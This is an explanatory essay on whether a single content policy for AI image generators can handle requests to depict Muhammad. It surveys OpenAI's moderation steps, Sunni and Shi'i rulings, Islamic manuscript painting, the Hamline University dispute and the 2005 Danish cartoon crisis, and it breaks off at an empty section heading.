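# Can one global content policy govern contested religious images? Depictions of Muhammad and the caricature controversies

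## The question: one rule, many communities

Many Muslims believe that nobody should make a picture of Muhammad, the prophet of Islam. Other Muslims have painted him, in books and for the home, and Muslim teaching varies more than outsiders often assume. Non-Muslims have drawn him as well, sometimes to inform and sometimes to mock. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed a set of cartoons of him. Protests, lawsuits and killings followed those cartoons and later ones, which made the issue a concern for editors, courts and governments. Companies that run image generators, AI systems that make or edit pictures on request, now have to take a position too.

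A *depiction* is any picture of a person, whether devotional, scholarly, neutral or hostile. A *caricature* is a drawn depiction that exaggerates to mock or criticise. The distinction matters because some people object to every depiction of Muhammad and others only to caricatures.

People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put the figure at more than 3 billion. OpenAI offers the same product in Denmark, Pakistan, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, though not in Iran, according to its *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Pakistanis can pay for a subscription in their own currency, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT Go launches in Philippines, Pakistan & 14 more countries*.

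Social media companies met this problem first. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) adopts a definition of platform governance that involves the company, its users, and the governments of the places where it operates. A platform moderator looks at a picture that somebody has already made and posted. It comes with a caption, an account, usually an audience and often a complaint. The company can leave the picture up, take it down, or geo-block it, withholding it in one country while leaving it available elsewhere.

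The operator of an image generator has much less to go on. It must decide from the request alone, before any picture exists, and it cannot know whether the result will hang in a bedroom or go on a placard. Refusing the request prevents the drawing from being made, at least with that tool, whereas a drawing that a platform takes down still exists on its maker's computer. Usually only the user learns of the refusal. The operator's system also makes the picture rather than just hosting it, so for a believer who thinks that making the image is itself wrong, whether or not anybody sees it, the operator is in the same position as a painter.

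### What happens to a request

OpenAI describes its filters in system cards, which document a model's safeguards and tests. Based on its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a request to draw Muhammad would pass through four steps.

1. A language model reads the request and compares it with the company's content policy, that is, its rules on what the system may produce. If it finds a violation, the user gets a refusal and no drawing begins.
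2. Another model, which handles both text and pictures, checks everything that is about to go into the generator, including any photograph or scan that the user has uploaded. It considers the upload and the instruction together, since an innocent photograph and an innocent-looking sentence can add up to a malicious edit.
3. The image model draws the picture.
4. The checking model from step 2 examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and withholds it if it breaks the policy.

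A developer can apply a rule about religious figures at any of these checks, when preparing the training data, or when the system rewrites a user's request. OpenAI filters its training data for explicit and other sensitive material. A developer who also removed every labelled picture of a given person would leave the model with little information about how artists have shown him. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the version of the generator that reasons before it draws has learned to turn a violating request into a safe one. Under a strict rule, a user who asked for Muhammad's face might receive his name in calligraphy instead of a refusal.

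A ban on depicting Muhammad would be hard to enforce by checking only the finished picture, because no agreed likeness of him exists. Unless the picture carried a caption or some convention borrowed from manuscript painting, the check could not distinguish him from any other bearded man in a robe from his century. OpenAI trains its checking model to consider the intent behind the prompt as well, which helps. Still, the ban would probably have to rely mostly on the words of the request, and a user can get around that by leaving out the name.

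Users do not always find out which check blocked their request. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) audited five generators in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*. Some requests were blocked at the prompt, and others only after the model had generated an image. Microsoft's Image Creator sometimes returned a black screen, a blurred picture or fewer than the usual four pictures.

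These safeguards need a policy to enforce, but the published policy gives little detail on religious figures. In a footnote to the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI names "religious figures" and "religious satire" among the less common categories that its safeguards should cover. It does not say there whether a respectful picture of a prophet breaks the rules or only an insulting one does. More broadly, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes the decisions behind content policies at companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek as opaque to researchers and regulators.

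### What "one global policy" could mean

A "global content policy" here refers to what a single company does across all the countries it serves, on top of whatever national law requires. It does not mean one policy for all companies, because no existing body could impose that. Law and company practice are hard to separate. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, which assesses six jurisdictions and eight AI providers, treats the two together as the conditions under which generative AI shapes expression worldwide. Even for a single company, the phrase has at least three meanings, and people who argue about global policies often have different ones in mind.

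A policy has a *uniform outcome* if the same request gets the same answer everywhere. Refusing every depiction of Muhammad is a uniform outcome, and so is agreeing to draw every one.

A *uniform standard* is a single test that applies everywhere but can give different answers in different contexts. Suppose the test is whether a picture is incitement, meaning advocacy of hatred that is likely to cause discrimination, hostility or violence. The same cartoon might be allowed in a quiet year and prohibited in a city where mobs are already burning houses. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), which proposes one scale of values for all generative AI, somewhat resembles such a standard. One sample request in its layer for cultural, historical and religious sensitivities is for a realistic picture of the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem collapsing in flames while settlers cheer. The model should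 refuse because the picture combines the destruction of a shrine with political incitement. A picture of the mosque on an ordinary afternoon would presumably be allowed.

A *uniform procedure* sets who decides and how, but not what they decide. For example, a company might refer every disputed religious image to a panel from the user's own country and promise to follow the panel's verdict. Verdicts would then vary by country even though the procedure was the same everywhere.

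Even "follow the law of the country the user is in" can be a global policy. A company can apply it on every continent, which makes it a uniform procedure in which national legislatures decide what is allowed. Whether a policy has a uniform outcome depends on what counts as the same request. If the user's location is part of the request, no two requests from different countries are ever the same, and every policy trivially has a uniform outcome. The definition is useful only if "the same request" means the same words and the same attached files, regardless of who sends them or from where. A purpose that the user states in the prompt is then part of the request, but one that the company guesses from an internet address is not.

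"Settle" is also ambiguous. A rule *decides* a case if it yields an answer, which even a coin toss would do. A rule *ends a dispute* only if the losing side comes to accept the answer, or at least the authority of whoever gave it, as a litigant may comply with a judgment they think is wrong. A single rule could clearly decide every request for a picture of Muhammad, since "refuse them all" would do so. Whether a single rule could end the dispute is a much harder question. A rule could also fall between the two if people on both sides disliked it but could regard it as fair.

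Some rules in use fail even the low bar. All five providers in the audit by Riccio and colleagues prohibited "shocking" content, but as Riccio and colleagues note, what shocks people in one society may be mundane in another. Unless the rule specifies who must be shocked, a reviewer could use it to refuse or allow a picture of Muhammad.

### When two norms collide

Religious prohibitions differ in whom they bind. A *norm for members* binds only members of the community. Jewish dietary law is an example, since observant Jews do not generally think that a Christian does wrong by eating pork. A *norm for everyone* is a prohibition that its holders think binds outsiders too.

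The norms "members must not depict Muhammad" and "outsiders may depict him" are compatible. One person can consistently hold both, and neither is violated if Muslims refrain and some Danes draw him. But "nobody may depict him" contradicts "outsiders may depict him", because it forbids outsiders from doing what the other norm permits.

Even this contradiction is only about what people are allowed to do. People can still comply with both norms, because a permission doesn't require anyone to act. If every outsider chose not to draw Muhammad, nobody would break either norm. For conduct to clash, the other side has to claim something stronger, for instance that a teacher ought to show students a historical painting, or that nobody may stop a cartoonist from publishing. And it is not obvious that a company that declines to draw Muhammad is stopping anybody, since people can still draw him themselves.

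The difference between the two kinds of norm matters a good deal for a company that runs an image generator. The company has very little to do under a norm that applies only to members of a religion. It would have to know each user's religion to enforce the norm, and a Muslim user who accepts the norm can follow it by not asking for the picture. A norm for everyone also applies to outsiders, including the company.

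Prohibitions also differ in what they cover. A ban on mocking Muhammad allows devotional portraits, but a ban on depicting him does not. The second ban creates a conflict between Muslims who accept such portraits and Muslims who reject them.

Existing filters take little account of such differences. In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) observe that filters typically screen prompts and images against a single harm label for every market, and they propose treating harm as a property of both the image and the culture. On their view, a label that ignores culture still reflects the standpoint of the people who annotated the data and designed the test. An experiment by the *Guardian* gives some idea of what a standpoint can look like in practice. Chatbots removed the hijab from a picture of a woman on request, according to Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images,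 Guardian finds* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both did this but declined to remove a woman's dress, and that ChatGPT explained that removing the dress would expose the body. Someone who regards uncovered hair as exposure could object to removing the hijab for the same reason.

Tying harm to a culture, however, is of limited help with depictions of Muhammad. Jang and colleagues divide their material into six regions, one of which is the Middle East, so Isfahan and Riyadh would presumably share a label. They also excluded items from their benchmark whose meaning was disputed or depended strongly on context. That was sensible for a benchmark, but depictions of Muhammad are disputed in this way, both within regions and within Islam.

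For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) asked university students in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India to collect generated images they found harmful. The students' comments identified breaches of religious norms that the usual safety categories omit. Many of the examples show people breaking a rule, such as Muslims gambling in Mecca or visitors entering a temple in sandals. A designer could fix the temple image by removing the sandals. But for those who reject all depictions of Muhammad, any picture of him breaks the rule, and no change to the scene would help unless it removed him.

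### Five requests and four positions

The following requests differ in ways that pull the possible policies apart.

| | Request | Who asks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A copy of a fourteenth-century Persian miniature that shows Muhammad | An art history teacher in Minnesota |
| B | A devotional portrait of Muhammad with a veiled face | A Shi'i household in Isfahan |
| C | A mocking caricature of Muhammad | A Danish magazine |
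| D | The same caricature, in the same words | A student in Lahore |
| E | A respectful portrait of a Sikh Guru, one of the ten human teachers whom Sikhs revere | The maker of a children's video |

Requests C and D have identical wording, so a policy with a uniform outcome has to treat them alike, and any policy that separates them must use information outside the prompt, such as the user's location. Location may matter most to the student, since Pakistani law punishes insults to the Prophet. Requests A and C ask for different pictures, so a company can tell them apart without knowing the user's location, provided its checks can distinguish a faithful copy from mockery. If the teacher uploads a scan of the miniature, the check on inputs also applies.

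Request B is difficult for anyone who defends refusal as respect for Muslims, because the person refused is a Muslim at prayer. Iran is also not on OpenAI's list of supported countries, and the company warns that users may lose their accounts if they use its services from unlisted countries, so the household would need another company's generator or help from a relative abroad. Request E involves no Muslim norm. It tests whether a rule written with Muhammad in mind covers another community's case, or whether each community would need its own rule.

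People who have thought about such cases tend to take one of four positions. A company could refuse depictions of Muhammad everywhere, regardless of who asks or why. It could allow them everywhere, including caricatures, under the same rules as pictures of anyone else. It could apply one standard from human rights law in every country and refuse only what amounts to incitement. Or it could vary the rule by place, and refuse to make a drawing in Lahore that it would make in Copenhagen.

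## What Islamic traditions have taught and painted

A company building an image generator would get different answers from different Islamic authorities on whether pictures of Muhammad are allowed. The leading institutions of Sunni Islam, the branch to which most Muslims belong, forbid all pictures of him. Some of the highest authorities in Shi'i Islam, the second-largest branch and the majority in Iran and Iraq, permit respectful ones. Artists working for rulers of both branches have painted him.

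### The Quran and the hadith

The Quran has no verse about pictures of Muhammad or pictures in general. It condemns idol worship and tells how Abraham smashed his people's idols. In another passage, spirits make statues for King Solomon, and nothing in the text suggests disapproval.

The case for a ban comes from the hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did. A questioner in Khan's *Are AI-Generated Images Permissible* cites one of the best known, which appears in the two collections Sunnis trust most. According to it, those who imitate God's creation by making pictures will receive the worst punishment on the Day of Resurrection. In another hadith, God orders image-makers to bring their creations to life, which they cannot do. Other reports are milder. In one, Muhammad objected to a curtain with figures on it that his wife Aisha had hung up, so she cut it up for cushions, which he used.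 Some jurists concluded that a figure on a floor or a cushion is tolerable because nobody would revere it there.

Jurists found two reasons for a ban in these reports. One is the risk of idolatry, since people may come to worship a picture they revere. The other is that anyone who makes an image of a living being claims a power that belongs to God. These reasons lead to different rules. The fear of idolatry counts against a portrait on a shrine wall but hardly against an illustration in a history book. The objection to imitating creation covers every human and animal, so a portrait of Muhammad would be no worse in this respect than a portrait of anyone else.

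Neither reason fully explains why institutions that accept most pictures still forbid pictures of prophets. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta is the state body that issues fatwas, or legal opinions. Its *Depicting the prophets and messengers in movies* permits painting and acting if they serve a respectful purpose, but makes an exception for prophets because of their rank. It cites a hadith that Satan cannot take Muhammad's form in a dream, and reasons that God protects prophets from impersonation. The same hadith threatens hellfire for anyone who deliberately tells a lie about Muhammad, and Dar Al-Ifta worries that film-makers will add false details to prophets' lives. Indonesia's council of Islamic scholars, MUI, also relies on the warning about lies.

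No portrait of Muhammad survives from his lifetime, so any picture of him shows an invented face. But early Muslim writers recorded that he was of medium height, with wavy hair and very dark eyes, and all Islamic traditions accept such written descriptions. In the seventeenth century, the Ottoman calligrapher Hâfiz Osman arranged them in an ornamental panel called a *hilye*, which families could hang where others might hang a portrait. A user could paste the same description into an image generator and get the kind of picture the panel was designed to avoid.

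### The painted record

Muslim artists have painted Muhammad since at least the early thirteenth century. Such pictures were never common, and artists kept them out of mosques and copies of the Quran. These are some of the main examples:

| Work | Place and date | Made for | How Muhammad appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warqa and Gulshah*, a romance | Konya, about 1200–1250 | Unknown | Face visible |
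| *Compendium of Chronicles*, a world history | Tabriz, about 1306–1314 | The Mongol court of Iran | Face visible |
| *Book of the Ascension* | Herat, about 1436 | The Timurid court | Face visible, surrounded by gold flames |
| Nizami's *Five Poems* | Tabriz, 1539–1543 | The Safavid shah Tahmasp | Face veiled, surrounded by flames |
| *Siyer-i Nebi*, a life of the Prophet | Istanbul, 1595–1596 | The Ottoman sultan Murad III | Face veiled, surrounded by flames |
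| Printed posters and postcards | Iran, late twentieth century | Ordinary buyers | A youth in a turban, face visible |

Rashid al-Din, who compiled the *Compendium*, was a minister to the Mongol rulers of Iran, who had recently converted to Islam. One painting in it shows the angel Gabriel bringing Muhammad his first revelation in the hills outside Mecca. Smarthistory's *Images of the Prophet Muhammad*, a teaching essay on these works, explains that such pictures accompanied a text and that an individual reader would have viewed them privately while holding the book. They were meant for instruction, not worship.

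The ascension, Muhammad's night journey to Jerusalem and up through the heavens, was probably the most popular subject. Artists in Herat under the Timurids and in Tabriz under the Safavids painted him riding Buraq, a creature with a horse's body and a human head. Reciters sometimes used illustrated manuscripts when they told the story aloud to groups of men on the anniversary of the ascension. The best evidence for this comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though much older manuscripts seem to have been used in the same way.

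Veils and flames became more common in paintings of Muhammad in the early sixteenth century. Smarthistory, drawing on the art historian Christiane Gruber, offers a mystical explanation, in which the veil directs the viewer towards a spiritual perception of Muhammad and the flames represent God's light shining from him. A growing unease about showing his face might also explain the veil. Some painters left the face blank and wrote "O Muhammad" in the space. Later owners scratched or smeared the face in many of the older paintings, which shows that unease did develop at some point.

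Paintings of Muhammad come from Sunni as well as Shi'i traditions. Murad III, a Sunni sultan who claimed leadership of the Muslim world, commissioned the *Siyer-i Nebi* for his son. Its more than 800 paintings included scenes of Muhammad's birth, battles and death.

The Iranian posters show a handsome boy in a turban, with a caption that names him as Muhammad. The image comes from a photograph of a young Tunisian that the European photographers Lehnert and Landrock took in 1905 or 1906 and sold as a postcard. Some captions attribute the original to Bahira, a Christian monk who, according to tradition, met the young Muhammad and recognised him as a future prophet. The Paris Review compares this story to the chain of transmission that authenticates a hadith. The attribution also protects the printers, since it makes the first artist a Christian and dates the picture to before Muhammad's prophethood.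 Iran's public art is more cautious. A 2008 mural at a Tehran intersection, for example, shows Muhammad on Buraq with his face veiled.

### What authorities rule today

On 30 June 1999, the research academy of Al-Azhar in Cairo, the most prestigious centre of Sunni learning, forbade depicting prophets in any form of art, according to Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. It extended the ban to ten of Muhammad's companions and to his household, which includes his cousin and son-in-law Ali and his grandson Husayn. Shi'a revere both men as Imams, the rightful successors of the Prophet, and many hang their portraits at home. A company that adopted Al-Azhar's rule in full would therefore refuse Shi'i users pictures of Ali and Husayn as well as of Muhammad.

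Meah writes in *Does Drawing the Prophet Muhammad or Any Other Prophet Entail Disbelief* that Sunni scholars unanimously prohibit drawing any prophet, even with honourable intentions, but that drawing one does not by itself make a Muslim an unbeliever. Questions on Islam, in *I have seen miniature paintings of some prophets*, also objects to such drawings, even though old paintings of prophets exist. It argues that no drawing can match the prophet it depicts, so any drawing risks disrespect and may give viewers wrong ideas.

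By contrast, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior Shi'i cleric in Iraq, allows people to draw Muhammad, earlier prophets and the Imams, or show them in film or theatre, on two conditions. His office writes in *Pictures* that there is "no problem" if the maker shows due respect and the scene does not detract from their holy image in viewers' minds. It repeats this answer in *A Code of Practice For Muslims in the West*, a handbook for followers who live among non-Muslims.

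Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, gave a similar answer about pictures of the Imams in halls used for mourning ceremonies, according to IslamQuest's *What is the Islamic law about pictures ascribed to the Imams (a.s.)* (2011). He saw no problem in principle, as long as the pictures were not disrespectful by customary standards. Al-Musawi, in *Are there any Shia scholars who say that making pictures*, notes that Muslims in Turkey, Iran and Eastern Europe accept drawings of the Imams because pictures of holy people are accepted in the local culture. Under Khamenei's test, a portrait could be acceptable in Isfahan but not in a town where people found it shocking, so even the permissive Shi'i position would not give a company one answer for every country.

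Shi'i permission for images also has limits. In an encyclopedia article on sculpture, Ahmadi reports that most Sunni and Shi'i jurists forbid statues of living beings, though a minority would limit the ban to cases such as idolatry. An image generator that produced files for a 3D printer could therefore break a rule that its flat pictures did not.

Sunni and Shi'i authorities both reject mockery of Muhammad. A caricature of him violates both Sistani's conditions and Al-Azhar's ban. A company that wants a norm shared by both branches could refuse disrespectful depictions and allow the rest. But Sunni authorities who forbid all depictions would find that rule far too weak, because it would still allow pictures they consider sinful.

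### Rulings on AI

Muftis, the scholars who issue fatwas, have mostly treated AI images as they treat other images. In *Ruling on Converting Photographs into Drawings Using Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Jordan's Iftaa Department allows people to turn photographs into drawings with AI if the content and form are consistent with Islamic rulings and values. The mufti of Malaysia's Federal Territories applies the ordinary rules on drawing to AI pictures of the dead, according to TechNave's *Mufti explains the law for generating AI Images of deceased people*. He notes that most scholars forbid drawing people without a good reason, but he exempts images for preaching and learning.

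A programmer asked Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta whether he could use AI to make a video of a client's dead father, recreating an event from the father's life. In *Creating an AI-generated video of a deceased person*, Dar Al-Ifta replies that whether this is allowed depends on the video's use and purpose. Vetogate's *جائز في هذه الحالة، الإفتاء توضح حكم عمل فيديو بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Egyptian news report on the ruling, lists some objectionable uses: making the dead man say things he never said, distorting the facts, or using the video to avoid accepting his death.

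In September 2026 Dar Al-Ifta took a much firmer line on AI scenes of Judgement Day, forbidding them outright, the Egyptian journalist الأحمدى (2026) reports in *ما حكم تصوير يوم القيامة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Dar Al-Ifta argued that only God knows what that day will look like, and that an AI system can only assemble a scene from data, probabilities and human imagination. Pictures also stick in the memory, so viewers may eventually confuse a video clip with what their religion teaches.

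None of these rulings deals with pictures of prophets, but Dar Al-Ifta would probably forbid them. Al-Azhar's resolution covers any form of art. The objection to inventing an appearance for Judgement Day also applies to Muhammad's face, though less strongly because people saw him and left descriptions. A video in which he spoke new lines would also attribute to him words he never said. Sistani's answer mentions drawings and film, and his conditions concern respect and the effect on viewers, so a respectful AI portrait would probably satisfy them.

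Who is responsible for an AI image is less clear. Miah, in *The Islamic Ruling on Realistic Images Created by AI*, follows the strict view that making pictures of living beings is forbidden and extends it to AI. He compares prompting a generator to using a camera or telling someone else to make the picture, because the image results directly from the person's instruction. By that reasoning, the user has made the image. This does not clear the company that runs the generator, since a painter who works on commission also makes the picture.

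### Does the rule bind non-Muslims?

If the ban on depicting Muhammad binds only Muslims, a company owned and run by non-Muslims does not break it. In its ruling, Dar Al-Ifta describes a duty that is mandatory "upon Muslims" and warns producers against causing strife in the Muslim community. This wording suggests that the ban applies only to Muslims, but Dar Al-Ifta was advising Muslims and had no particular reason to discuss anyone else.

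Classical jurists disagreed about whether God's detailed commands apply to unbelievers. Many in the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools of law, thought they did not. Most jurists in the other schools thought that unbelievers would answer in the afterlife for breaking them. In practice, Muslim rulers generally let Christians and Jews keep customs that Islam forbids to Muslims, such as drinking wine. Around 721 the caliph Yazid II did order the destruction of images in churches, but the policy did not last. Within a few decades the theologian John of Damascus wrote his defence of Christian icons while living in the caliphate.

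Jurists were much stricter about insults. Most outside the Hanafi school held that a Christian or Jew who insulted Muhammad lost the protection of the Muslim state and could be put to death. Hanafis generally held that this protection remained, but they allowed the ruler to punish the offender. Classical law therefore contains a norm against insulting Muhammad that applies to everyone under Muslim rule. It would cover a mocking caricature more readily than a respectful portrait.

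The MUI decision comes closer to a ban on depiction that binds outsiders. In July 1976, responding to *The Message*, a film about the rise of Islam that never shows Muhammad, the council rejected every depiction of the Prophet in pictures or film. It urged the government to bar pictures and films showing Muhammad or his family from entering or circulating in Indonesia. This demand would bind Christian importers and foreign studios as well as Muslims, but only within Indonesia, so a company could comply by geo-blocking the images there.

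Some Muslims have asked non-Muslims to remove images of Muhammad. In 1955 a statue of him was removed from a New York courthouse at the request of the ambassadors of Indonesia, Pakistan and Egypt. In 1997 the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, asked the United States Supreme Court to remove or sand down a carving in its courtroom that shows Muhammad among history's great lawgivers. The court refused. Taha Jabir al-Alwani, a jurist who led a council of Islamic law scholars in North America, then wrote a fatwa on the carving. He considered who had made it and why, and concluded that American Muslims should appreciate the honour the sculptor had intended. His opinion shows that a Sunni jurist could oppose images of Muhammad among Muslims and still welcome one made by outsiders, though it does not show that most jurists would excuse non-Muslims.

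Sometimes altering a picture was enough, without removing it. After the German magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a picture of Muhammad in 1999, it received protests and threats. Nadeem Elyas, who led the Central Council of Muslims in Germany, asked the magazine not to print the picture again and suggested whitening out the face. *Der Spiegel* ran a version with a whitened face on its cover in 2001.

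### How old is the strict ban?

Gruber, who teaches at the University of Michigan, is the most prominent proponent of the view that the strict ban is recent. In a 2015 essay for *Newsweek*, she wrote that the Quran does not forbid images of Muhammad and that no fatwa in the historical record explicitly and decisively forbids them. The closest decree she could identify was one the Taliban published in 2001, shortly before they destroyed the Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan.

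That date is too late. MUI's 1976 decision and Al-Azhar's 1999 resolution are both explicit. Al-Azhar had objected as early as 1926, when the Egyptian actor Youssef Wahbi planned to play Muhammad in a film and gave up the role under pressure from its scholars and the king. Centuries earlier, the Syrian jurist al-Nawawi, who died in 1277, held that making a picture of any living being, which includes Muhammad, was a major sin. He wrote this in a commentary on hadith, so it does not strictly contradict a claim about fatwas.

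A narrower version of Gruber's argument holds up better. The general objection to pictures of living beings is old, but explicit institutional bans on showing prophets appear to date largely from the twentieth century, and several were responses to cinema. The Paris Review describes Iran's taboo on showing Muhammad's face as partly a modern reaction to the West. Smarthistory points to the spread of the teachings of Muhammad ibn Abd al-Wahhab, an eighteenth-century Arabian reformer who opposed anything resembling veneration of a person. Saudi money and influence later carried his ideas abroad, although other Muslim communities had held strict views independently. Western scholars also contributed, since early twentieth-century books on Islamic art taught that Islam forbade figures, despite thousands of surviving examples.

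Defenders of the ban can accept nearly all of this history. A believer in Jakarta or Cairo cares about what Islam requires now, and the institutions that Sunnis consult almost unanimously support the ban. Sunnis make up well over four-fifths of the world's Muslims. A royal court's behaviour also doesn't settle Islamic law, since Persian and Ottoman rulers drank wine and nobody concludes from this that Islam permits it.

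The comparison with wine is good but limited. Rulers who drank were generally breaking a rule they acknowledged, while the *Siyer-i Nebi* was a pious book, and the painters who gave Muhammad a veil and a halo of flames were plainly trying to honour him and seem to have thought they were doing something good. Today's muftis agree with one another, but it is less certain how ordinary Muslims feel about a fourteenth-century miniature in a museum or a textbook.

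A company should probably give more weight to the present view than to the medieval one, because its decisions could offend people today. The history still matters when the company explains its policy. It could truthfully say that most Sunni authorities forbid pictures of Muhammad, but not that Islam has always forbidden them or that everyone who makes one intends an insult.

### The Hamline University case

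In October 2022 Erika López Prater, a part-time instructor at Hamline University in St Paul, Minnesota, showed students in her online world art survey two of the paintings that Smarthistory discusses. One, from the *Compendium of Chronicles*, shows Gabriel appearing to Muhammad. The other is a scene from the *Siyer-i Nebi* in which Muhammad's face is veiled. Her syllabus had warned that the course would include images of holy figures, including Muhammad, and invited students with concerns to contact her. She warned the class again before showing the paintings, so that students could look away or leave.

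A student who led the campus Muslim Student Association complained to López Prater after the class and then to the administration. Other Muslim students, who were not taking the course, supported the complaint. López Prater finished the semester, but the university withdrew its plans for her to teach in the spring. In November an administrator sent an email to the whole campus calling what had happened in the class "undeniably inconsiderate, disrespectful and Islamophobic". In December the university's president, Fayneese Miller, co-signed a message saying that respect for the Muslim students should have taken priority over academic freedom.

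Gruber brought the case to wider attention that month with an essay in *New Lines Magazine* and started a petition for López Prater. She objected that the university had labelled a reverent work by Muslim artists as hatred of Muslims. The student's objection did not depend on the artist's motives, because if seeing any picture of Muhammad is wrong, seeing a reverent one is wrong too. The warnings did not fully answer her complaint either, since she also felt that showing the paintings at all treated Muslims in the class as people who did not belong.

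Muslim organisations took opposite sides. The Muslim Public Affairs Council, a national advocacy group, defended López Prater in January 2023 and urged the university to reverse its decision, stressing the diversity of Muslim views and the painting's devotional origin. The director of CAIR's Minnesota branch called the showing of the paintings Islamophobic. Two days later CAIR's national office contradicted the branch, saying that it discouraged people from displaying images of the Prophet but saw no evidence that López Prater had acted out of Islamophobia. This statement left room for Muslims to wish that she had not shown the paintings and still think that she had done nothing to deserve losing work, a position the university had overlooked.

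López Prater sued in January 2023. On the day the lawsuit became public, the university conceded that its use of the word "Islamophobic" had been flawed. A week later, full-time faculty voted 71 to 12 to ask Miller to resign, and in April she announced she would retire the following year. The American Association of University Professors investigated and concluded Hamline had violated López Prater's academic freedom.

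In September 2023 a federal judge, Katherine Menendez, dismissed most of the lawsuit, including the defamation claim, but allowed a claim of religious discrimination under Minnesota law to proceed. López Prater argued that Hamline had penalised her for not being Muslim and for not following a religious rule for Muslims against showing the images. The two sides later settled, so no jury decided whether she was right.

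## The caricature controversies, 2005 to the present

The Hamline student objected both to the pictures themselves and to the way that showing them treated Muslims, but she could hardly accuse the painters of mockery. Cartoonists have given people that further reason to object, and since 2005 their drawings have led to boycotts, court cases and murders. The same critic often makes several objections at once, but they are separate:

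- *The objection to depiction.* Nobody should draw Muhammad, however respectfully.
- *The objection to insult.* This drawing mocks or degrades him.
- *The objection to treatment.* The publisher is picking on Muslims, often a minority who already face hostility, and the drawing is one more example.

A company that banned every picture of Muhammad would satisfy people who object to any depiction of him. Banning only caricatures would satisfy people who object to insult, provided the company could tell which pictures were insulting. The company could do much less for people who object to how Muslims are treated, because they are also complaining about politicians, employers and the police.

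### From twelve drawings to burning embassies

In September 2005 the Danish writer Kåre Bluitgen said he had struggled to find an illustrator for a children's book about Muhammad because artists feared reprisals. Nobody has confirmed his account. When the newspaper *Politiken* asked him to put it in touch with the artists, he refused.

*Jyllands-Posten*, then Denmark's largest daily, decided to find out how common such fear was. Its culture editor, Flemming Rose, invited the 42 members of the newspaper illustrators' union to draw Muhammad as they saw him. Fifteen replied, of whom twelve sent drawings and three declined, only one of them out of fear. This was weak evidence of self-censorship, and the editor-in-chief, Carsten Juste, decided to run the drawings as an opinion piece in the culture section instead of as news. *Politiken* then asked 31 of the country's cartoonists whether they were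 willing to draw Muhammad. Twenty-three were, six declined out of respect for the Muslim ban, and one declined out of fear.

The drawings appeared on 30 September 2005 with a text by Rose, who argued that believers in a democracy must put up with ridicule. The drawings varied a great deal. Kurt Westergaard drew a bearded man with a lit bomb in his turban. Another cartoonist showed Muhammad in heaven telling suicide bombers to stop because there were no virgins left. A third drew a man leading a donkey through a desert. A fourth avoided the task by drawing a Danish schoolboy named Muhammad, who had written on the blackboard in Persian that the newspaper's editors were reactionary provocateurs. People who objected to any depiction of Muhammad would reject even the drawing of the man with the donkey, but people who objected only to insult would have little reason to mind it.

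Danish Muslim groups met within days to plan a response, and about 3,500 people marched peacefully in Copenhagen on 14 October. By then the envoys of ten countries, including Egypt, Turkey, Pakistan and Indonesia, and the Palestinian representative had written to the prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, to ask for a meeting. Besides the cartoons, they complained about a far-right radio station, remarks by a member of parliament and a statement by the culture minister, and they asked the government to take those responsible to task under Danish law. Rasmussen did not grant the meeting. He replied that his government had no means of influencing the press and that anyone who felt wronged could go to court. Twenty-two former Danish ambassadors later criticised him for refusing the meeting, since he could have listened to the envoys without censoring anybody.

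Muslim organisations went to the police. In January 2006 a regional prosecutor dropped the case because the cartoons concerned a matter of public interest. The director of public prosecutions agreed, but added that Rose had wrongly described Danish law, which did not give people an unrestricted right to mock religion.

In December delegations of Danish imams travelled to Egypt, Lebanon and Syria to seek support. They carried a 43-page dossier containing the cartoons, their own letters and three pictures that *Jyllands-Posten* had never printed. One was a blurry photograph of a man with a pig's snout, supposedly Muhammad, which a news agency had taken at a pig-squealing contest in France. Another showed a dog mounting a Muslim at prayer, and the third was a drawing of Muhammad as a demonic paedophile. The imams said that Danish Muslims had received these pictures anonymously, and offered them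 as evidence of the hatred Muslims faced in Denmark. But many people abroad thought the pictures came from the newspaper, and BBC World wrongly reported that it had printed one of them. As a result, some protesters were angry about pictures that *Jyllands-Posten* had never published.

Copies of the dossier also circulated at a summit of Muslim heads of state in Mecca, which condemned the cartoons. In January 2006 a small Norwegian Christian magazine reprinted them. Saudi Arabia recalled its ambassador from Copenhagen, and shoppers in the Gulf stopped buying Danish food. On 30 January *Jyllands-Posten* apologised for giving offence, but not for publishing the cartoons. Two days later *France Soir*, *Die Welt* and several other European newspapers, many acting in solidarity, printed some or all of them. A crowd burned the Danish embassy in Damascus on 4 February, and protesters set fire to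 the consulate in Beirut the next day, according to Middle East Forum's *The Cartoons that Shook the World*, an interview with the political scientist Jytte Klausen.

*The New York Times* reported at least 200 deaths worldwide, but Cartoon Body Count, a website that tallied deaths from news reports, listed 139, and some later accounts give almost 250. Hardly any of the dead had a connection with Denmark. Police shot protesters in Afghanistan. At least ten people died in a riot in the Libyan city of Benghazi after an Italian minister defended the cartoons. In northern Nigeria, crowds attacked Christians and their churches, in a conflict that had begun long before the cartoons were published.

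The boycott cost Danish businesses about 134 million euros between February and June, according to the BBC, and roughly halved Danish exports to the Middle East. The dairy company Arla lost 10 million kroner a day at first, although it had no part in the newspaper's decision to publish the cartoons. Westergaard lived under police protection until his death in 2021. In 2010 police shot and wounded an attacker who had broken into his home.

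### What caused the protests?

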